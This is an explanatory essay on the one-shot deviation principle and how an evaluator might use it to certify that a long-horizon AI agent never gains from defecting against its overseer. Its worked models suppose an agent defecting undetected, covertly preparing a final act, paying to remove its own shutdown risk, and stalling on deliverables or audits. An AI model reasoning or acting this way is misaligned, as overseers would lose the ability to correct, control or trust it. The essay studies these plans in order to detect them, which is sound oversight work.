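# The one-shot deviation principle and the certification of long-horizon AI agents

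## What does the one-shot deviation principle say, and what game do an AI agent and its overseer play?

The one-shot deviation principle is a theorem of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Under certain conditions, it gives a short test of whether someone who acts many times in a row has the best available plan. If changing a single action would not improve the outcome for that person at any point the game could reach, then neither would any longer or more elaborate change. Economists use the theorem to study bargaining, cartels and other long-running dealings. It also appeals to anyone who has to vouch for an AI agent, an AI system that carries out work by taking many actions in sequence.

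Suppose a company puts such an agent to work in January. An *overseer*, the developer or operator, monitors the agent and can shut it down. An outside *evaluator* must judge whether the agent would ever gain from *defection*, which means acting for its own payoff against the overseer's wishes. Good behavior through May is little evidence about June, because an agent that planned to defect in June would have left the same record. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a paper on how to test AI systems that may be strategic, is motivated by the same concern that standard testing may not work on them.

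Agents already do enough work for this to matter. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), from a group that evaluates AI systems, agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress is cheap to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries, which are the skills a well-timed defection would call for. (METR's "time horizon" figures are about something else. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they measure how hard a task is, in human working time, and not how long an agent runs on its own.)

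The evaluator can't test every plan. Game Theory 101's *The One-Shot Deviation Principle* describes a game with 16 two-way decisions, which has 2¹⁶ or 65,536 complete plans, and so 65,535 alternatives to the plan being tested. An agent that chooses once a day between honest work and defection has about 10⁵⁴ possible schedules for six months, not counting plans that react to events. If the game never ends, the number of plans is infinite. In the 16-decision game, the principle would cut the 65,535 comparisons to 16, one for each decision.

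### The terms

A *player* is anyone who makes choices in the game and has a stake in its outcome. Here the players are the agent and the overseer. A *history* is everything that has happened before a given decision. When the agent decides what to do in March, for example, the history might be "honest in January, honest in February, no alarm".

A *policy*, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives an action after every possible history. An example is "Work honestly unless the overseer cuts my budget, and then stop working." The policy has to include what the agent does after a cut, even if the cut never comes. A history is *on-path* if the policy can produce it and *off-path* if not. If an agent's policy is always to be honest, any history in which it defects is off-path.

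A *payoff* is a number that measures how much of what it wants a player gets in one period, say 1 for a month of honest work. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each period of delay. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 today if it comes next month, and as 0.81 if it comes the month after. A player adds up its discounted payoffs, so a payoff of 1 in every period forever adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

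A policy is a *best response* if no other policy earns the player more against the other players' fixed policies. When every player's policy is a best response to the rest, the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* also requires each policy to be a best response after every history, including off-path histories, which never occur when all players follow their policies. This rules out empty threats. For example, an overseer might announce that one late report will mean permanent shutdown, even though losing the agent would hurt the overseer far more than any number of late reports. The agent always files on time, so the overseer never has to act, and neither could do better by changing policy alone. These policies form a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because after a late report the overseer would do better to keep the agent running.

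### The principle

A *one-shot deviation* changes the policy's action at one history and follows the policy everywhere else. In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, the economist Ray calls a policy *unimprovable* if no one-shot deviation does better at any history. An optimal policy is unimprovable because no alternative does better, including one-shot deviations. The theorem is the converse, that an unimprovable policy is optimal, and Ray credits it to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming.

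In symbols, let V(π, h) be the total discounted payoff that the agent can expect from history h onward if it follows policy π. Let A(h, a) be the *advantage* of action a at h: what the agent gains, compared with V(π, h), by taking a once and then returning to π. The principle is then:

> If A(h, a) ≤ 0 for every history h and every action a, then V(π′, h) ≤ V(π, h) for every history h and every policy π′.

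The first half of that line is about single actions, and the second half is about every possible plan, including plans with infinitely many changes. If each player's policy passes the test, given the others' policies, the policies together form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Yildiz's MIT lecture slides, *Single deviation-principle*, describe the test as a procedure that holds fixed the other players' policies and all but one of the player's own moves, then checks whether changing that move helps.

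The principle assumes continuity at infinity, which means that differences in play that begin only in the far future have a vanishing effect on total payoff. It also assumes that the agent ranks plans consistently over time and remembers what it has seen and done. The check must cover every history and use the agent's actual payoffs.

*Repeated Games*, a set of course notes from the London School of Economics, gives a standard example. Two players meet in every period. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other 0. Both follow the rule "cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever". There are two kinds of history to check. After a defection, a player who cooperates once gets 0 instead of 1 and changes nothing later, so the player is worse off. Before any defection, cooperating is worth 2/(1 − γ), while defecting once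 is worth 3 now and 1 in each later period, or 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when γ is at least 1/2. The notes then raise the question of how anyone can be sure that checking one deviation was enough, "however complicated" the others might be.

### The honest-work game

The game for an agent and its overseer can be simpler still. In each period the agent either works honestly or defects. Honest work gives it a payoff of 1 and defection gives it D, which it keeps whatever happens next. The overseer detects a defection with probability 0.5 and then shuts the agent down, and the agent's payoff is 0 forever after that. There are no false alarms, and a defection that the overseer misses leaves no trace. We can test the policy "always honest" with γ = 0.9.

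Honest work for ever is worth 10. Now let the agent defect once and then go back to honest work. It collects D today. With probability 0.5 it is still running next period, with a future worth 10 from there, and with probability 0.5 it has nothing. The deviation is worth

> D + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = D + 4.5.

The check passes if D + 4.5 is at most 10, which means D is at most 5.5. Equivalently, the immediate gain from defecting instead of working honestly, D − 1, must be no more than the 4.5 of future earnings that defecting puts at risk.

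One comparison is enough here because the agent is either shut down, with no decisions left, or running, with the same prospects whatever it did before, since the overseer keeps no record of defections it missed. The same comparison therefore applies in June as in January, and in the off-path histories where the agent has already defected without being detected.

If the principle holds, longer plans shouldn't do any better, and in this game it is easy to work them out directly. Let W be the value of defecting in every period. Then W = D + 0.9 × 0.5 × W, which gives W = D/0.55. At D = 5.5 that is exactly 10. The endless plan breaks even at the same point as the single defection, so the single-step check gave the right answer about a plan that it never looked at. Some other plans, on either side of the threshold:

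| Plan | D = 5 | D = 5.5 | D = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Defect once, in month one | 9.50 | 10 | 10.50 |
| Defect once, in month six | 9.70 | 10 | 10.30 |
| Defect in months one and two | 9.28 | 10 | 10.73 |
| Defect in every month | 9.09 | 10 | 10.91 |

Every plan to defect loses below the threshold and gains above it. Below it, waiting until month six only makes the loss smaller as seen from January. The evaluator who found that a single defection gains 0.5 at D = 6 would have been right that the honest policy fails, but wrong to take 0.5 as the most the agent could gain, because the endless plan gains 0.91.

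With γ = 0.99 the agent cares much more about the future. Honest work is worth 100, one defection followed by honesty is worth D + 49.5, and the threshold goes up to 50.5. Defecting for ever is worth D/0.505, which again equals 100 at the threshold. For a detection probability q, the general condition is

> D ≤ 1 + γq/(1 − γ).

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) describe a similar arrangement in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. Employers cannot observe effort without cost, and the prospect of losing a job worth having keeps workers from shirking. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) has a version with several players, in which a lone departure from cooperation raises an alarm with some probability, and an alarm ends the cooperation.

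The lecture notes assume that every player sees all past actions, but this overseer misses half of the defections. The agent's side of the check is still valid because, once the overseer's policy is fixed, the agent faces a one-person decision problem with some randomness. Ray notes that the theorem covers such problems if expected payoffs replace payoffs.

### What the evaluator has to fix first

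None of these sums can start until the evaluator has written down the agent's payoffs, the overseer's response and the policy under test.

The payoffs (1, D, and 0 after shutdown) and the discount factor are all on the agent's own scale, and nobody may know them for a real AI system. These numbers tend to be missing even in models of people and institutions. For example, *The Tragedy of Productivity* has no measured discount factor or detection probability for either of its applications.

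The overseer's response matters as much as the temptation. If the detection probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, with γ back at 0.9, the threshold drops from 5.5 to 1.9. If detection stays at 0.5 but the overseer suspends the agent for one period instead of shutting it down, one defection is worth D + 8.55 and the threshold is 1.45. The evaluator also has to decide whether defection could end the oversight. In the honest-work game it can't, and patience favours honesty. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, builds a model where it can. The agent earns r per step and risks shutdown with probability p at each step however well it behaves, so staying cooperative is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), the same form as D/0.55. The agent can remove the risk for good at a one-time cost C, and patience makes this more attractive. With p = 0.01 and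 γ = 0.9, it would not do so even at no cost, because the takeover uses up a step's earnings. With γ = 0.99, it would do so at any cost below about 48.7r.

Saklakov compares only "confront now" with "never confront" and relies on intuition to justify leaving out the plans in between. The one-shot deviation principle can justify this rigorously. In this model, confrontation is final, so it is a one-shot deviation from "never", and the situation is the same at every step before it. If confronting now is no better than never confronting, then confronting later is no better either.

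The third item, the policy under test, is what the agent returns to after its one change. The same action can have a different advantage under a different policy. At D = 5, an honest agent loses 0.5 by defecting once. For an agent that always defects, the policy is worth 9.09, and one honest period would raise that to 9.18. The agent must also deviate only once. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI that chooses between acting and asking while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. It studies "one-state deviations", which change the AI's action at one state of the world. If that state recurs, so does the changed action. In the honest-work game, the agent makes decisions only in the "running" state, so a one-state deviation from honesty would mean defecting in every period. That would be worth D/0.55, whereas the one-shot deviation is worth D + 4.5.

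With all three items in place, a pass means that "always honest" is the agent's best response to this overseer after every history. A subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires that the overseer would really shut down a useful agent after catching it in a defection, and the evaluator would need the overseer's payoffs too to check that.

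## Why can checking single steps rule out long plans?

In the honest-work game, the long plans were simple enough to work out directly, and none of them beat honesty unless a single defection did too. The proof of the one-shot deviation principle shows why by taking a long plan that supposedly does better and undoing its changes one at a time, starting with the last.

### The proof

Let π be an unimprovable policy, with the overseer's policy fixed throughout. Suppose that after some history h, another plan π′ is worth ε > 0 more than π. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, derives a contradiction from this in three steps.

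The first step is to shorten π′, because the argument starts from the last change and a plan that departs from π infinitely often doesn't have one. If the far future matters little enough, the agent can return to π after some date T and lose less than ε/2. The shortened plan still beats π by more than ε/2, and all its changes come at or before T. In the honest-work game, T can be small. At D = 6, defecting every month gains 0.91 over honesty, and defecting for only five months before returning to honest work gains 0.89.

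The next step is to undo the last change, at date T. From any history the agent might face at that date, the shortened plan differs from π in at most one action, so it is a one-shot deviation, and we assumed that no one-shot deviation raises the agent's payoff. Restoring π's action therefore doesn't lower the payoff from T onward. Nor does it lower the payoff as seen from h, because everything before T stays the same. Manea restores the action after every history at date T, not just one. This matters when chance plays a part, since the agent may reach T through several histories.

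The third step is to repeat the second. The last change now comes at T − 1 or earlier, and we can remove it by the same argument. After finitely many rounds, no changes are left and the plan is π. No round lowered the plan's value, so π is worth at least as much as the shortened plan. But the shortened plan was worth more than π, a contradiction.

Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, also presents the argument as a search. The search starts with a long plan that improves on π, undoes its changes one at a time, starting from the last, and stops when the value drops. The change whose removal lowered the value is a profitable one-shot deviation. So every long plan that improves on π contains at least one step that would be an improvement by itself, at the history where the plan takes it. That history is on the path of the long plan but may be off the path of π.

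### Where the assumptions come in

Cutting the plan off requires continuity at infinity. Let u(y) be the agent's total payoff from a complete course of play y. In symbols, the condition is

> sup |u(y) − u(y′)| → 0 as t → ∞,

where y and y′ range over all pairs of courses that are identical up to period t, and "sup" is, roughly, the largest difference among them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium* gives the example of two bargaining strategies that differ only after a billion rounds, which should yield very similar payoffs.

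Discounting usually satisfies this condition. Dall'Ara notes in *Repeated Games with Observable Actions* that it holds whenever the total payoff is a discounted sum of per-period payoffs that stay within fixed bounds. In the honest-work game with D = 5.5, every period pays between 0 and 5.5. If two courses of play agree for the first t periods, their total payoffs can therefore differ by at most 55 × 0.9ᵗ, which is about 0.28 after 50 periods and 0.0015 after 100.

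Ray's version of the condition lets the cutoff date depend on the course of play. *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2015) shows that the two versions are equivalent if each decision has finitely many options. It also shows that the principle needs only half of the condition, the half called lower semicontinuity. The proof suggests why. Cutting a plan off doesn't break the argument if the shortened plan is worth more than the endless one. The argument can fail only if an endless plan is worth much more than every shortened version of it.

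Undoing the changes requires Ray's other assumption, consistency. It says that if two courses of play share a beginning and one is at least as good as the other overall, it is also at least as good from the point where they diverge. The proof uses the converse, that a course at least as good from that point is at least as good overall. Both hold with discounted payoffs, because the value of a plan at h is what the agent collects before date T, plus the value from T onward multiplied by a fixed power of γ. A change that does no harm at T therefore does no harm at h. This could fail for an agent whose priorities shift as a date approaches.

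The second step also assumes that the agent can change its action at one history without changing it at others, which requires telling those histories apart. And it assumes that the evaluator has checked the history where the last change occurs, wherever that is.

The principle doesn't need continuity in a game with a final period. If the agent's contract runs from January to December, every plan has a last change, in December at the latest, and the proof can start there. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove more generally that the principle holds without any continuity condition if each player moves only finitely often in every possible course of play, no matter how many options the player has at each move.

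### From Blackwell to games

Blackwell's 1965 paper, "Discounted Dynamic Programming", was about a single decision-maker. Dynamic programming is the study of making a series of decisions when each affects the next. Blackwell assumed discounted payoffs that add up over time, and Ray points out that such payoffs automatically satisfy both assumptions.

Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, extends the result to a wide class of games by holding the other players' policies fixed, as we did with the overseer's. His examples include games with "termination threats", in which a principal keeps dealing with an agent who complies and ends the relationship with one who deviates. The honest-work game is similar, but its overseer misses half of the deviations.

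Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced continuity at infinity in their 1983 paper, *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*. They showed that the subgame-perfect equilibria of an infinite game are limits of approximate equilibria of the same game cut off after a finite time. (In an approximate equilibrium, players may pass up small gains.) The first step of the proof cuts the game off in the same way. He and Sun (2020) credit the 1983 paper with proving that subgame-perfect equilibria exist in infinite games that have finitely many actions and are continuous at infinity. Fudenberg and Jean Tirole used the continuity condition in their 1991 textbook, *Game Theory*, where Theorem 4.2 is the one-shot deviation principle for infinite games in which players observe all past actions. Manea teaches the theorem in this form.

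Meanwhile, researchers studying one-player problems had found the weaker condition. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, who trace it to a 1984 paper by Blair, extended it to games with many players.

### A plan that needs preparation

The obvious worry is that single-step checks could miss a plan whose early steps all reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the agent can't gain by defecting immediately but can prepare to defect later. Honest work still earns a reward of 1 per period and γ is 0.9, so staying honest has a discounted value of 10. A period of preparation, such as gaining access to another system, earns only 0.8 because it takes time away from work. The overseer doesn't notice the preparation. After three such periods, the agent can take a final action that earns 20 and ends the game.

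The whole plan is worth

> 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.729 × 20 ≈ 16.7,

far more than honesty. But an evaluator who follows an honest agent around will find nothing wrong. One preparation followed by honest work for ever is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. The comparison is the same next month and every month after that, so every check on the path of honest play passes.

Now undo the plan from the end, as in the proof:

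| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Three preparations, then the final act | 16.75 |
| Three preparations, then honest work | 9.46 |
| Two preparations, then honest work | 9.62 |
| One preparation, then honest work | 9.80 |
| Honest work throughout | 10 |

The plan's value drops only when the final act is removed, so the profitable one-shot deviation is that act, taken at the history that follows the three preparations. There it is worth 20, while honest work is worth 10. The check on "always honest" fails only at this history, which honest play never reaches.

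The evaluator has to measure the gain from a deviation starting at the history where it happens, not from the beginning of the game, a general point that Ali makes. Consider a policy that differs from "always honest" only in taking the final act if three preparations are already in place. Measured from January, it is worth exactly 10, the same as honesty, because the agent never prepares.

So single-step checks can detect long plans, including plans that lose at every step but the last, as long as the evaluator checks off-path histories.

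If the agent would take the final act after three preparations, then "always honest" isn't its policy, and the evaluator should test the policy it does have. The next table does this for five policies, to show whether a more accurate description of the agent brings the problem onto the path. Each number is the advantage of the action that the policy does not take, at a history with that many preparations. A positive number is a failed check.

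| Policy | 0 preparations | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +10 |
| Honest, but takes the final act after 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +8.8 | −1 |
| Honest, but finishes the plan after 2 | −0.2 | +7.72 | −0.88 | −1 |
| Honest, but finishes the plan after 1 | +6.75 | −0.77 | −0.88 | −1 |
| Carries out the plan from the start | −0.67 | −0.77 | −0.88 | −1 |

Each row corrects the mistake in the row above, which moves the failure back by one preparation. Agents with any of the first four policies work honestly forever if nothing disturbs them. The failure doesn't reach a history that such an agent visits until the fourth row, where the agent is one preparation away from carrying out the whole plan. An evaluator who checks only on-path histories would pass the first three policies.

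The last row passes everywhere because carrying out the plan is the agent's best policy. An unimprovable policy is best for the agent, but it may not be the one the overseer wanted.

A failed off-path check doesn't always mean that the agent would do better by abandoning honesty from the start. If the final act yielded 10.5 instead of 20, the check after three preparations would still fail, by 0.5. But the full plan would be worth only 9.82, less than honesty, because the agent would lose more on the preparations than it gains from the final act. To learn whether the agent has a reason to reach the history where the check fails, the evaluator must include the losses along the way.

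### One check at the start is not enough

On-path checks can mislead even in an ordinary repeated game. Ali sets an exercise in which Ann and Bob each choose to work or shirk in every period. Each gets 3 if both work and 1 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 4 and the other gets −1. Both play tit-for-tat, working in the first period and then copying the other's last choice. On the path both always work, so the only on-path histories to check are those in which neither has shirked.

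With a discount factor γ of 0.3, and each total multiplied by 1 − γ to give an average per period, working forever is worth 3. If Ann shirks once and goes back to tit-for-tat, she and Bob take turns shirking, and her payoffs run 4, −1, 4, −1 and so on, averaging 2.85. This is less than 3, so the on-path check passes. But if Ann shirks forever, she gets 4 once and then 1 in every later period, averaging 3.1, which is more than she gets by working.

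Her gain comes from the second step. After she has shirked once, tit-for-tat requires her to work while Bob shirks, which is worth only 0.15 from that point on, whereas shirking again is worth 1. For any discount factor of at least 1/4 but less than 1/3, the on-path check passes even though she would gain by shirking for ever.

Covering off-path histories can be easy if they fall into a few kinds. MIT OpenCourseWare applies the test to two players who divide a sum of 1 by taking turns to make offers, with the sum losing value in each round of delay. If γ is 0.9, the proposer in equilibrium keeps 0.526 and offers 0.474, and the other player accepts that or anything better. Play ends in the first round, so every later round is off-path, and so is every other offer. There are infinitely many of these histories. But the players' prospects never depend on earlier offers, and a few comparisons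 cover everything:

- A responder who turns down 0.474 will get 0.526 a round later, which is worth 0.474 now, so refusing gains nothing. By the same sum, accepting a lower offer would lose.
- A proposer who offers less than 0.474 meets a refusal and gets 0.474 a round later, worth 0.426 now, when 0.526 was available. Offering more than 0.474 just gives money away.

In the original honest-work game, one comparison was enough for a similar reason: every period in which the agent was running looked the same. In games where the periods differ, the evaluator has to consider one-shot deviations at every history. The principle is easy to misread as requiring only a single check at the start, but "one-shot" refers to the deviation, which changes one action.

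The date of a defection can determine whether it is profitable, even without any preparation or off-path behavior. In the earlier honest-work game, with a detection probability of 0.5, we can let the payoff from defection, D, start at 2 in period 0 and rise by 10% per period, perhaps because the agent handles increasingly valuable systems. A single defection followed by honest work is still worth D + 4.5, so the threshold for D is still 5.5.

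In period 0 the check passes comfortably, with 6.5 for defecting against 10 for honesty. It keeps passing through period 10, when D is 5.19, but fails in period 11, when D reaches 5.71, and in every later period. All of these histories are on the path of honest play. An evaluator who ran the check only in period 0 would have certified an agent that had a good reason to defect within the year.

Continuity holds in this example. The temptation grows by a factor of 1.1 per period while discounting multiplies it by 0.9, so its discounted value falls by 1% per period. The far future therefore matters less and less, though the decline is slow, and the one-shot deviation principle applies. Checking period 11 is enough to correctly rule out "always honest."

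The first failed check doesn't predict when the agent will defect, though. Seen from period 0, a single defection in period 11 gains only 0.06. An agent that planned to defect only once would do best to wait until period 35, when the gain is about 1.27, so thirty periods of honest work would be no evidence that the failed check was a false alarm.

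## Where does continuity at infinity fail, and does it matter for interactions that end?

In the last example, the temptation to defect grew by 10% per period, but discounting shrank it slightly faster, so its present value still approached zero. If the present value of distant payoffs doesn't approach zero, a policy can pass the single-step check at every history, on-path and off-path, and still be the worst policy available.

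Ray gives an example with one player, who chooses a or b in every period, forever. The player earns 1 for choosing a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. The policy "always b" earns 0, and switching to a in any finite number of periods still earns 0. "Always b" is therefore unimprovable, although "always a" earns 1 and no policy does worse than "always b".

The proof of the one-shot deviation principle fails here at its first step, which cuts the better plan off at some late date. In this game, cutting the plan off at any date removes all of its value. "Always a" and "a for t periods, then b forever" are identical up to period t, but their payoffs differ by 1 however large t is. Ray calls the game "rather silly, but perfectly legitimate". The same failure can occur with more familiar payoffs.

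### More policies that pass every check

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe a two-player game that they call an infinite centipede. The players alternate, starting with player 1 at move 1, and each either stops the game or lets it continue. If the game stops at move w, both players get −1/w when w is odd and 1/w when w is even. If nobody ever stops, both get 1.

Suppose player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops. The game then ends at move 2 and each player gets 1/2. Player 1 can't gain by changing any single action. For example, stopping at move 3 would give player 1 −1/3, while continuing gives 1/4 because player 2 stops at move 4. Player 2 can't gain from a single change either. Continuing at move 2 and then stopping at move 4 would give player 2 1/4 instead of 1/2, and continuing once is also worse than stopping at every later move. These strategies therefore pass every one-shot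 deviation check, even though player 2 could get 1 by never stopping.

| Player 2's plan | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Stop at move 2 | 0.5 |
| Stop at move 4 | 0.25 |
| Stop at move 10 | 0.1 |
| Stop at move 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Never stop | 1 |

An evaluator working down this table would see payoffs falling towards 0 and nothing to suggest the last row. In the earlier example with three preparations, the plan also lost value at every step but one, and the check at its final act exposed it. That check isn't possible here because this plan has no final act.

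In a third case, the agent cares about its long-run average payoff per period rather than a discounted total. Suppose honest work pays 1, defection pays 3, and the overseer never notices anything. With discounting, a single defection would gain 2, so "always honest" would fail the check. But one defection in T periods raises the average by only 2/T, which goes to 0 as T grows. Any finite number of defections likewise leaves the long-run average unchanged. "Always honest" therefore passes every check, even though permanent defection pays three times as much.

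"Always defect" passes too, because one honest period doesn't change the average. Any other fixed schedule also passes, such as defecting in every tenth period for an average of 1.2, so with these payoffs the evaluator learns nothing from a pass.

Whether trained agents discount at all is a separate question. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) notes that many theorists, including Aumann and Maschler, have favored undiscounted payoffs, but it objects that giving up impatience altogether is "throwing the baby out with the bathwater".

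The fourth case comes from gambling. A gambler has a 0.49 chance of winning each bet, stakes 1 on the first, doubles the stake after every loss, and goes home after the first win. Whenever the win comes, it covers all the earlier losses and leaves a profit of 1. If the gambler gives up after N straight losses, the plan is worth

> (1 − 0.51ᴺ) × 1 − 0.51ᴺ × (2ᴺ − 1) = 1 − 1.02ᴺ,

which is always negative. It comes to −0.02 for one bet, −0.22 for up to ten and −6.24 for up to a hundred. But a gambler who never gives up will win sooner or later with probability 1, and so makes a profit of 1 with certainty.

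The policy "never bet" passes the one-shot check at every history, because a single bet of any size loses 2% of the stake on average, no matter how much the gambler has already lost. Every doubling plan with a limit is worse than not betting, and only the unlimited one is better.

Discounting doesn't solve this problem if the stakes can grow fast enough. At γ = 0.9, a gambler who multiplies the stake by 2/0.9, or about 2.22, after each loss has the same discounted wins and losses as the original doubler. Capping the stakes solves it. If no bet can exceed 512, the tenth in the doubling series, the plan must stop after ten bets and is worth −0.22. An evaluator of an agent that trades with borrowed money would therefore want to know whether anything limits the size of its positions.

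### Why only upward jumps matter

In each of these games, an endless plan is worth more than any of the finite plans that approach it. The one-shot deviation principle still holds if the endless plan is instead worth less than those finite plans. Two one-player games in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (Streufert, 2023) make a useful comparison. In both, the player can leave in any period, and staying for ever gives a payoff of 0.

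Ann gets 1 if she leaves, however late, and less than 1 if she stays forever, so her payoff jumps downward at infinity. The policy "always stay" fails the one-shot deviation check in the first period, because leaving immediately would give her 1.

Bob gets −1 if he leaves in any period and 0 if he never leaves, so his payoff jumps upward at infinity. The policy "always leave" gets him −1. Staying for one period and then leaving also gets him −1, so the policy passes the one-shot deviation check in every period, even though he would do better by never leaving.

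Bob's position resembles that of an agent that must submit to an audit on a day of its choosing and loses 1 unit of reward when it does. If the agent doesn't discount, the policy "submit today" passes the one-shot deviation check because submitting tomorrow would lose the same amount, even though postponing the audit forever would lose nothing. With γ = 0.9, waiting a day would reduce the loss from 1 to 0.9, so the policy would fail the check on the first day.

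Streufert calls the condition that Bob's game violates *lower-convergence*. It requires that the amount a player could still lose by leaving an endless course of play shrinks to zero as play goes on. Bob can always still lose 1. Because his policy is to leave in every later period, staying in this one alone would not benefit him. Streufert proves that under lower-convergence a version of the principle holds even in games with hidden moves. In those games, the evaluator has to consider changes to everything a player does between the start of one subgame and the start of the next, instead of changes to single actions.

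Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's condition, lower semicontinuity, also rules out upward jumps. Let y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on be courses of play that agree with y for longer and longer. The condition is

> lim inf u(yₙ) ≥ u(y) as n → ∞,

which means that the payoffs along the way can't remain below the payoff at the limit by any fixed amount. In games without chance, if every player's payoff satisfies it, the policies that pass every single-step check are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also allow other definitions of what it means for courses of play to approach one another, within technical limits. This extends the theorem to more games, but no permitted definition rescues the centipede.

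According to Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, Sobel's 1975 work on one-player problems assumed in effect that payoffs don't jump downward at infinity. *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (Blair, 1984) continued that work and showed that the principle instead requires that payoffs don't jump upward at infinity. It also gave an example in which the principle fails without that assumption.

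Suppose, as is common, that an agent's payoffs are never negative in any period and add up, with or without discounting. If the agent cuts a plan off late enough, it has already collected almost all of the plan's value, and nothing that happens afterwards can reduce what it has collected. The endless plan is therefore worth at most slightly more than the shortened one. Bob's game is different because it contains a cost that he can postpone for ever.

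Continuity at infinity fails when a temptation grows by a factor of more than 1/γ per period. In the honest-work game with a detection probability of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, suppose the payoff from defection, D, starts at 2 and grows by 20% per period instead of 10%. Its discounted value then rises by 8% per period, so continuity fails. But the single-step test still works because no payoff is negative. "Always honest" first fails the test in period 6, when D reaches 5.97, above the threshold of 5.5. The agent has no best time to defect, because waiting longer always increases the gain. Seen from period 0, a single defection gains 3.5 in period 12 and 12.2 in period 24.

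A failed check shows that a better plan exists whether or not continuity holds, because the profitable one-shot deviation is itself a better plan. The evaluator needs continuity only to conclude that a policy is optimal when it passes every check. Without continuity, that conclusion isn't guaranteed, but it can still be true, as a third game of Streufert's shows. Eda gets 1 if she leaves in an even-numbered period, −1 if she leaves in an odd-numbered one, and 0 if she stays for ever, so her payoff jumps in both directions at infinity. In an even period, a policy passes the check only if it earns her 1 from there, since she could get 1 by leaving at once. In an odd period, a passing policy must have her stay, since she can then collect 1 instead of the −1 she would get by leaving. Any policy that passes all the checks is therefore optimal, even though no general theorem guarantees it.

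### What the checks establish without continuity

Passing every check still rules out a great deal. Computer scientists have names for what it establishes, which come from *formal verification*, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system will behave as intended. They often model the system and its environment as players who move around a graph for ever. *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2015) defines a *weak* subgame-perfect equilibrium as one in which no player can gain, after any history, by departing from its policy finitely many times. In a *very weak* one, no player can gain by departing once.

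If no single deviation is profitable at any history, then no plan with finitely many deviations is profitable either, even without continuity at infinity. The proof removes the last deviation first and works backward. An evaluator who has checked every history for profitable single deviations therefore only has to worry about plans with infinitely many. Discounted payoffs rule those out too, so equilibria defined by resistance to one, finitely many, or any number of deviations all coincide. Long-run average payoffs don't guarantee this, because they can jump up or down when the number of deviations becomes infinite.

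One of Brihaye and colleagues' examples fits an agent and an overseer well. Suppose that in each round the overseer either extends the deadline for the agent's project or cancels it, and after an extension the agent either delivers or asks for more time. The players care only about the eventual outcome, not about delay itself. The overseer prefers delivery to cancellation, and cancellation to endless extensions. The agent prefers endless extensions to delivery, and delivery to cancellation.

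Suppose the overseer always grants an extension and the agent delivers at its first opportunity. If the overseer cancelled instead, it would lose the delivery. If the agent asked for more time once, or even ten times, before delivering, it would be no better off. The policies pass every check and form a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium. But an agent that always asked for more time would get its favorite outcome, because this overseer would always agree.

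The game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Simple policies fail because one player always does better by deviating. If the agent always asks for more time, the overseer does better to cancel, but if the overseer is about to cancel, the agent does better to deliver first. If the agent is about to deliver, the overseer does better to extend, and if the overseer always extends, the agent does better to keep asking.

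Abramsky and Winschel (2018), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, prove a form of the one-shot deviation principle that doesn't assume continuity but requires that the policy under test always bring the game to an end. Their main example is the dollar auction, in which the losing bidder also has to pay. They find that in equilibrium one bidder always stops and the other always continues.

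Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically*, dispute what this result means. Abramsky and Winschel define an equilibrium as a set of plans in which no player gains from changing one choice at any position, so their principle doesn't rule out gains from switching to an entirely different plan. Capucci and colleagues prove that ruling out gains from single changes also rules out gains from switching plans, but their proof requires continuity when plans are endless.

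Bob's game supports their objection. "Always leave" ends the game immediately from any position and passes every check, but Bob would do better never to leave. It isn't enough for the tested policy to end the game, because alternative plans may not. This isn't a problem in the dollar auction if endless bidding means an unlimited loss for both bidders, as Capucci and colleagues assume.

*On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria* (Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues, 2016) suggests that resisting plans with finitely many deviations may be enough when engineers design a controller, a program that has to behave well in an environment it doesn't control, even if an endless plan could still do better. Equilibria that meet this lower standard, called weak equilibria, also exist more often than full ones. For example, every game with finitely many possible outcomes has a weak equilibrium.

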